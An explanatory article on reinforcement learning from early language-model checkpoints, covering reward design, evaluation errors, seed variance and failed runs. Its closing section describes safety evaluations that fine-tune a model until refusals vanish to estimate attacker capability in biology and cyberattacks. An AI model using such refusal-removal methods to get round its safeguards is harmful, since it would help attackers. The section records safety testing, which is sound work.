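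Tsilivis and colleagues used supervised training of this kind in their experiments on school mathematics. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on half of the GSM8K problems, with tags around the reasoning and the answer, before reinforcement learning on the other half. In the run they show in detail, only 5% of the examples included any reasoning. After one pass through the examples, the model already followed the format but mostly gave short answers. Reinforcement learning from that checkpoint quickly raised its accuracy to that of the best model trained on full worked solutions. The experiment did not include a run without supervised training, so it shows that one pass was enough for this model, but not that it was necessary.

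In research on early checkpoints, supervised training on format may also teach the model the task. If it did, later success wouldn't show what the original checkpoint could have learned from reinforcement learning alone.

### Paying for the answer and the format separately

For the same experiments, Tsilivis and colleagues divided the reward into parts. A model earned 5 points for the answer tag, 5 for the thinking tag, 20 if the correct answer appeared anywhere in the output, and 100 if it was in the right place. A correct answer without tags therefore earned 20 points, and a wrong answer with both tags earned 10. Unlike the format penalty that made Llama-3.1-8B collapse, this reward never gives a well-formatted wrong answer more points than a correct one.

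Giving few points for tags offers limited protection because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within the group. If no rollout in a group of four has the correct answer and two have both tags, the rewards of 10, 10, 0 and 0 give advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. Rewards of 100, 100, 0 and 0 would give the same advantages. The weights matter only once some rollout contains the correct answer, and until then the model learns only the tags. Verma describes the result as a common trap, in which the format score rises to its maximum while accuracy stays at zero.

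Verma's remedy, like the one for endings, is to reward format only when the answer is correct. This prevents the model from getting reward for format alone, but a model that can't yet solve the task also gets no help with the format. Adding the format and correctness rewards together suits a model that solves some problems but formats its answers badly, because most groups of samples then contain a correct answer. Neither method teaches the task to a model that solves almost nothing, which needs easier problems or more supervised training first.

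### Reporting the parts separately

Separate scores are useful in an evaluation even if training uses a single reward. For the model in the invented example, the developer could report that about 95% of answers were correct, 18% of outputs ended properly and 17% did both. Readers would then see that the model could multiply but usually failed to stop properly.

*Breakdown of Autoregressive Multi-Step Reasoning Under Concentrated vs. Diffuse Attention Head Dropout* (2026) reports results in this way. The study disabled parts of language models while they reasoned, and compared concentrated with scattered disruption. It measured how often a model gave a final answer, how often it was right overall, and how often it was right when it gave one:

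$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{answer given}) = \frac{\text{correct outputs with a final answer}}{\text{all outputs with a final answer}}.$$

In one comparison with Qwen3-8B, overall accuracy was 12.4 points lower under concentrated disruption. Among outputs with a final answer, it was 11.4 points lower (80.5% against 91.9%), so missing answers explained little of the drop and the model's reasoning had got worse. In another comparison, counting only outputs with a final answer reduced the gap from 7.2 to 5.0 points, so missing answers explained more of it. The study also found 11 outputs without an answer line that the grader had marked correct because it fell back on the last number in the text.

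Conditional accuracy can overstate the ability of a model that finishes only easy problems. If the model completes 100 of 1,000 outputs and gets 95 right, its conditional accuracy is 95%, but it may be unable to solve the other 900 problems. Conditional accuracy is therefore informative only alongside the share of outputs that contain an answer.

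## Does a failed run show that an early checkpoint cannot learn?

Suppose a developer starts reinforcement learning from an early checkpoint, and accuracy on the test problems stays near zero. There are three possible explanations:

- The checkpoint lacks the ability. It produces no correct answers and hasn't learned enough of the parts for this training to build on.
- The checkpoint has some ability, but training gets no usable signal from it. Correct rollouts may be too rare, a software fault may spoil them, or the verifier may reject them.
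- The model learned the task and the evaluation missed it, as in some of the four-digit multiplication runs.

Different evidence supports each of them:

| Evidence | Lacks the ability | No usable signal | Evaluation missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many samples from the starting checkpoint, marked with a reliable grader | None correct | A few or many correct | Often some correct |
| Training reward | Stays at zero or at the level of guessing | Stays flat | Rises, and is also high on new problems |
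| Final outputs, marked again | Still wrong | Still wrong | Many correct |
| What would change the result | More or different training first | A repaired or longer run, or easier problems | A corrected evaluation |

Regrading the saved outputs usually shows whether the evaluation was at fault. The other two explanations are harder to tell apart, because in both cases the trained model really fails the test.

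### Failures that no new grading would rescue

The hardest multiplication task that Tsilivis and colleagues tried used seven-digit numbers, and only a tenth of its examples showed the working. None of the three models learned from those examples during next-token prediction, even after 38 hours on a GPU, and reinforcement learning then failed too. If they had learned the written-out method, they should have scored about 10% under sampling. Without it, a model can only guess, with a $10^{-14}$ chance of being right, so the verifier had almost nothing to reward. This fits the first explanation, but only for these checkpoints, since other models with the same architecture quickly learned to multiply when every example showed the working.

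Parity gives a less clear-cut case. When 5% of the examples showed the steps, reinforcement learning after 20,000 steps of next-token prediction did not reliably produce a model that could compute parity, whichever of three algorithms the researchers used. After 50,000 steps, all three succeeded more often at sampling temperatures near 1. Each step used 256 new examples, so we can work out how many long examples the models had seen:

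| Share of long examples | Steps before reinforcement learning | Long examples seen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20,000 | 256,000 | Unreliable |
| 10% | 20,000 | 512,000 | Success at most sampling temperatures |
| 5% | 50,000 | 640,000 | Success more often |

Three settings are too few to establish a threshold, but they suggest that how long a checkpoint was trained matters less than how often the method appeared in its training data.

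The same checkpoint can also succeed with one reward and fail with another, so a failure with one reward does not show that the checkpoint cannot learn. In a variation of the parity task, the training data also included medium-length examples that skipped some steps. After 5,000 steps of next-token prediction, the model had learned from the long examples but not yet from the medium ones. Reinforcement learning from this checkpoint succeeded with the ordinary reward but failed when the researchers subtracted a penalty of up to 0.4 for length. With the penalty, a correct long answer earned 0.6 and a short guess about 0.47 on average, so the benefit of working out the answer shrank from 0.5 to 0.13. After 50,000 steps, the model had learned the medium-length method as well, and training with the penalty made it accurate and brief.

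Even a checkpoint that scores at chance may have learned something that reinforcement learning can build on. Tsilivis and colleagues corrupted the written-out steps in another training set, so that each step had a 10% chance of being wrong and the errors carried forward. The final answers of long examples were close to random, and so were the models' sampled answers. With some combinations of algorithm and temperature, reinforcement learning still produced models that could compute parity. The models had presumably already learned the individual steps, although they rarely got through a whole row without an error. The researchers leave the explanation to future work.

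Later checkpoints don't always do better, either. In the experiments on school mathematics, when 1% of the examples included reasoning, accuracy stayed low when reinforcement learning started from the checkpoints after one and ten passes through the data, but it worked from almost all the others.

### A software fault that left nothing to reward

The dropout fault in the multiplication experiment is a clear case of the second explanation. The weights contained the skill, but with dropout left on, no rollout was correct, so training had nothing to reinforce.

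Dropout is especially harmful to long calculations. A four-digit product with its working takes 59 tokens, and almost any wrong digit spoils the result. If dropout made the model choose a wrong token one time in ten, the model would complete the output correctly only $0.9^{59} \approx 0.2\%$ of the time. Reinforcement learning on this task depends on these long outputs, because the short ones are guesses.

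A developer can catch such a fault by comparing the first-round training reward with the same checkpoint's sampled accuracy in an ordinary evaluation. The weights haven't changed yet, so the two numbers should agree if the prompt, temperature and grading are the same. If a checkpoint gets 25% of problems right in the evaluation, the chance that 32 independent rollouts all fail is about one in 10,000, so a first-round reward of zero would almost certainly mean a software fault. Tsilivis and colleagues had measured sampled accuracy throughout next-token training, so they could have made this comparison, although they don't say how they found the fault.

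Without the correction, every checkpoint would have failed, including the ones that later reached 100%. The results would have looked like strong evidence that reinforcement learning can't teach multiplication to a small transformer.

### Reinforcement learning after 4 billion tokens

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) tested how early reinforcement learning can begin. The researchers trained a language model with 1 billion weights from scratch on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them from mathematical texts, and saved checkpoints along the way. They trained each checkpoint further in three ways: GRPO alone, supervised training on one worked solution per problem, and supervised training followed by GRPO. They continued every run until its results stopped improving.

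They scored the models by pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, GRPO raised pass@1 from about 2% to about 18% for a checkpoint trained on only 4 billion tokens. A common rule of thumb for a model of this size is about 20 billion. For checkpoints trained on at least 10 billion tokens, GRPO alone did about as well as supervised training followed by GRPO, even though GRPO alone used no worked solutions.

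Results were weaker on MATH, a collection of competition problems. GRPO improved on the starting checkpoints by 5 to 10% but never matched supervised training. A larger model, with 4 billion weights, scored higher both before and after GRPO but gained no more from it than the smaller model did. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics to the smaller model's pre-training made the gains much larger, and GRPO alone then matched supervised training. The limited success on MATH therefore had more to do with the checkpoints' pre-training data than with their size.

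The scores before and after training come from different prompts. The starting checkpoints got eight worked examples before each question (8-shot prompting) because they couldn't reliably follow a bare instruction. The trained models got only the question (0-shot) because training had taught them the answer format. This difference probably makes the gain look smaller rather than inflating it, since the researchers also tested the starting checkpoints with fewer examples and eight gave the best scores. If they had tested all the models on bare questions, part of the apparent gain would have come from learning the format. The trained models might still have scored differently with examples in the prompt.

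### Identical rewards, different results

These early successes depended on the random seed. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some seeds led to large gains on GSM8K and others to almost none. *RL Excursions during Pretraining* (Bansal, Mohri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) ran four seeds for the early checkpoints and reported the best one, according to its project page. Reporting the best seed is a reasonable way to find out whether a checkpoint can learn at all, but it overstates what a single run would usually achieve.

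One failed run is weak evidence that an early checkpoint cannot learn. If half of all seeds succeed, a single run fails half the time, and four runs all fail about 6% of the time. If only a quarter succeed, the chance that all four fail rises to about 32%.

Bansal and colleagues compare a good and a bad seed from the checkpoint at 4 billion tokens and find that their training rewards are nearly identical. On new problems, however, the bad run's reward reached only 10%, all of it for format. Its pass@1 on GSM8K barely rose, and its pass@32 fell. The researchers suspect that the model in the bad run learned superficial patterns or memorised answers.

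The mismarked multiplication runs should also have shown a rising training reward with a flat evaluation score, so this pattern alone doesn't prove that the evaluation is wrong. To check, the developer has to apply the training reward to problems outside the training set. A model that has learned to multiply will still earn a high reward on new numbers, which the bad seed failed to do.

### When no rollout is ever correct

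In *RL Excursions*, even the earliest checkpoints sometimes answered correctly. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied a model that never answered correctly. They gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct a list of the connections in a star-shaped graph, in which several branches lead out from a central point, and asked it to find the path from the centre to a given end point. The difficult version of the task had ten branches, each ten points long.

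They tried Dr. GRPO, the simplified form of GRPO described earlier, and three methods designed to help when rewards are rare. Two of those three reward individual steps, and the third encourages varied answers. All four methods left the model with a success rate of zero. All four succeeded on an easy version with three branches of three points, where the model started at about 20%, so a basic programming error is unlikely to explain the failures.

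Rewards for individual steps didn't help because they still depended on complete solutions. To score a step, the program has a model finish the solution several times from just before the step and several times from just after it, then compares the success rates. If every attempt fails, both rates are zero and the step earns no reward. When Prakash and Buvanesh used stronger models to finish the solutions, about 50 to 60% of the steps received a non-zero reward. The model being trained still didn't learn, and its outputs often degenerated into repeated words or characters.

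The researchers then changed the training problems and went back to Dr. GRPO:

| Training problems (branches × points per branch) | Result on the 10 × 10 puzzle |
|---|---|
| 10 × 10 only | No success |
| 10 × 10 and 5 × 2 | No success |
| 10 × 10 and 2 × 5 | No success |
| 5 × 5 only | About 65% |
| 10 × 10 and 5 × 5 | About 85% |
| All four kinds | Success |

The 5 × 5 puzzles were easy enough for the model to solve sometimes and hard enough to require searching several branches, a method that also works on the larger graph. Training on the easier puzzles produced habits that didn't transfer. On puzzles with two branches, for example, the model learned to check two and then answer. A developer may not know which easier problems will help, but including all of them also worked.

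Before this change, the evidence pointed to the first explanation, because the model had never produced a correct answer and four methods had failed. The same model then learned the task with an ordinary algorithm and better-chosen problems, so it was able to learn the task even though it couldn't do it at the start. The experiment used one model and one artificial puzzle, so it doesn't show how often easier problems would make a failed run succeed in mathematics or programming.

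### How much does a checkpoint have to know?

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled everything their models saw before reinforcement learning. They generated arithmetic word problems with a known number of operations and trained models with 100 million weights on 10 billion tokens of them. In one experiment, these problems had 2 to 10 operations. They then applied GRPO with problems of different difficulty and measured pass@128.

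Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, a range the researchers call the "edge of competence", worked best. The starting model sometimes solved these in 128 attempts, and after training it also did better on problems with 15 to 20 operations, where it had started near zero. Training directly on problems with 17 to 20 operations didn't produce such gains. Training on problems within the original range raised pass@1 on that range but not pass@128, since the model could already solve nearly all of those problems in 128 attempts. In the star-graph experiment, training on somewhat easier problems also led to success on harder ones.

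A second experiment varied how much of the pre-training data came from one setting. The problems had the same underlying arithmetic but different settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. During pre-training, the chosen setting appeared only in simple problems with two operations, if at all. Half of the later GRPO problems used it. When the setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pre-training data, reinforcement learning failed to transfer the model's skill to it. When it made up 1%, the model could learn to solve problems in that setting with up to 20 operations.

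The evaluation in these experiments counted an answer as correct only if every intermediate step also matched, so a model that reached the right answer by an unrecognised route would have failed. This is unlikely to explain the large differences between settings, but a score of zero does not necessarily mean that the model could not find the answer.

The numbers also can't serve as general thresholds, because a share of 1% was enough for a change of setting in simple arithmetic, while 10% wasn't enough for seven-digit multiplication. The experiments consistently show only that a checkpoint needs some relevant skill, and that a small difference in earlier training can determine whether reinforcement learning works.

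### What a test of the starting checkpoint can show

Both groups suggest sampling from the starting model before training it. Bansal and colleagues found that checkpoints with a higher pass@k before GRPO generally had a higher pass@k afterwards. Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing training problems that the model usually fails on the first attempt but solves within $k$ attempts.

A pass@k of zero does not rule out that a checkpoint sometimes answers correctly. If none of 128 samples is correct, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3% (at 95% confidence). Training draws far more samples. Bansal and colleagues used 512 problems per step with 32 rollouts each, or 16,384 rollouts per step. At a success rate of one in 10,000, a test with 128 samples would include no correct answers about 99% of the time, while a training run of that size would produce one or two correct rollouts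 per step on average.

More rollouts per problem don't always produce a better model, though. In a separate experiment, Bansal and colleagues trained on problems that a model had solved at most 8 times in 64 attempts. Training with 5 rollouts per problem reached similar final accuracy to training with 64, and needed less computing. More rollouts can still allow a run to succeed if it would otherwise end before finding enough correct answers.

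A correct sample can also be misleading, because it may be a lucky guess. Tsilivis and colleagues show 32 rollouts from the first step of a GSM8K run, all for a question about someone's age. One gives the correct answer, 13, and earns 100 points, although its reasoning consists of the words "could not solve the problem". For tasks with short answers, the developer has to compare the success rate with that of guessing and read some of the successful outputs.

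### Checkpoints ranked by one fixed run

Researchers can rank many checkpoints by putting each through the same training run, but the ranking also reflects how well each checkpoint suits that run. *Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can develop AI systems. In one task, each agent had 12 hours to give Llama-3.2-1B more next-token training and prepare it for reinforcement learning. Every checkpoint then went through the same five hours of GRPO on mathematics, programming and science. The final score was the average accuracy on three benchmarks.

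The original model scored 0.095 after GRPO with no extra preparation, while three of the prepared checkpoints scored significantly lower, at 0.039 to 0.051. Zhou and colleagues found that this GRPO stage mostly taught the answer format, so the final score largely reflected the starting checkpoint. The lower scores therefore don't necessarily show that the agents had made the model worse at learning. The training reward rose mainly for models that didn't yet use the expected format, such as the original one, whose reward went from 0.002 to 0.131. It stayed flat or fell for models that already used the format, including the three best.

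Truncation accounts for much of the poor performance. Outputs were limited to 16,384 tokens, and both the reward and the evaluation scored truncated outputs as zero. Several of the weakest checkpoints had learned to imitate long reasoning but not to finish it. One of these, which the model Kimi K3 prepared with the tool Claude Code, exceeded the limit on 78% of its outputs for AMC, a mathematics competition, and 79% for a programming test. Long outputs also slowed training, so GRPO completed only about 90 updates in the five hours. Another weak checkpoint never put its program in the marked code block that the programming test required.

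Guessing would have scored 25% on the multiple-choice science test, but some checkpoints scored as low as 6%. A score that far below chance suggests missing or unreadable answers more than a lack of knowledge.

The best checkpoint, from Claude Opus 5.5, scored 0.319. The agent kept the long reasoning in its training data but made every example end in the format that the grader expected. It also tried two versions of the final training phase and chose the one that finished more of its outputs within the limit. GRPO completed only 97 updates from this checkpoint, hardly more than from the checkpoints whose outputs ran past the limit. The next two agents removed the reasoning and trained on short answers, which allowed 200 to 250 updates but led to much lower scores in mathematics.

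Here the training reward and the evaluation treated truncated outputs the same way, so scoring the outputs with both functions would not have revealed a problem. The low scores were also fair under the benchmark's rules, because the agents' task was to prepare a model for this particular stage. But the scores are poor evidence of what the weaker checkpoints could have learned with a higher limit, more time or brief training in how to end an answer. Some of these checkpoints also had other faults, such as very little training, so they might have scored poorly even if they had finished their outputs.

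### Failed training as evidence of safety

Developers sometimes train a model to find out whether it could become dangerous. If skilled people try to teach a model to carry out cyberattacks and fail, this is some evidence that criminals would fail too. It is weaker than the proof of ability that a successful run would provide, because a failed run shows only that a particular attempt didn't work. A mistake is also more serious here than in ordinary research, where wrongly giving up on a checkpoint wastes some computing. A developer who wrongly concludes that a model can't learn a dangerous skill may release it.

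Any of the three explanations could account for a failed run, so the developer has to rule out two of them before concluding that the checkpoint cannot learn. The developer needs to mark the trained model's outputs a second time, in case the grader missed successes. They also need to check that the rollouts contain some rewarded behaviour and that the same set-up can teach a comparable harmless skill. If the reward stays at zero, the star-graph experiment suggests adding easier problems before drawing a conclusion. The results from early checkpoints are a reason to run several seeds, and the best result matters more than the average because an attacker needs only one run to succeed.

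*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an evaluation of this kind. Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss, the researchers trained a nearly final version to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They wanted to estimate what an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing could achieve.

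An ordinary test would have been misleading. On one set of questions about biological threats, the safety-trained model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the additional training, it scored above the human expert baseline. The researchers took several precautions against underestimating the model:

| Reason for a misleadingly low score | Precaution |
|---|---|
| The model refuses | Reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance, until refusals were close to 0% |
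| The training is too weak | OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system and the model's highest reasoning setting |
| The model lacks tools or practice | A web browser, a command line, and problems from the two fields |
| Reinforcement learning is the wrong method | Supervised training on a stronger model's successful solutions |
| A single attempt misses the ability | Repeated attempts, and a vote among several answers |
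| The developer's own tests are incomplete | Tests by SecureBio, an outside organisation |

They also kept some problems out of training, which guards against the opposite mistake of counting memorised solutions as skill. They used a separate set to decide when to stop training.

In biology, training raised several scores substantially, partly by removing refusals. But in cybersecurity, the researchers trained on 264 hacking exercises, and the score on professional-level exercises rose so little that the increase could have been due to chance. The additional methods, including supervised training, added at most four percentage points. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the exercises.

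Wallace and colleagues investigated why the cybersecurity training had achieved so little. The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals could not improve its scores. Browsing rarely helped. Most failures came from weak general skills. The model misjudged time limits, made errors with tools or gave up too early, although it had already been trained extensively in these skills before the experiment. These findings are stronger evidence that the model lacked the ability than a low score alone would be. The evidence is weaker for the hardest tests, which simulated attacks on whole networks. Every model scored zero on them without hints, including OpenAI's stronger o3, so these tests couldn't show whether training had brought gpt-oss any closer to success.

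The researchers acknowledge that they may have underestimated the model. Their training set was small and contained no newly discovered flaws in real software. Their tools were simple, and systems that divide the work among several agents had done better in other studies. OpenAI had also filtered dangerous biological material out of the pre-training data, and an attacker could put some of it back.

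This last possibility matters because a 1% share of the pre-training data was enough to make reinforcement learning work in experiments by Zhang and colleagues. A failed run on a filtered model might therefore succeed after a modest amount of further pre-training. Wallace and colleagues have some evidence against this for biology. They gave similar anti-refusal training to o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced in the same way. It did no better than gpt-oss on the biology tests. But they didn't train gpt-oss on the missing data.

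The researchers concluded that gpt-oss added little risk beyond that of other open models, and this result contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. The precautions make this conclusion much stronger than one based on a single failed run. The conclusion still depends on the training methods of 2025, and a developer can't withdraw published weights when someone finds a better method.
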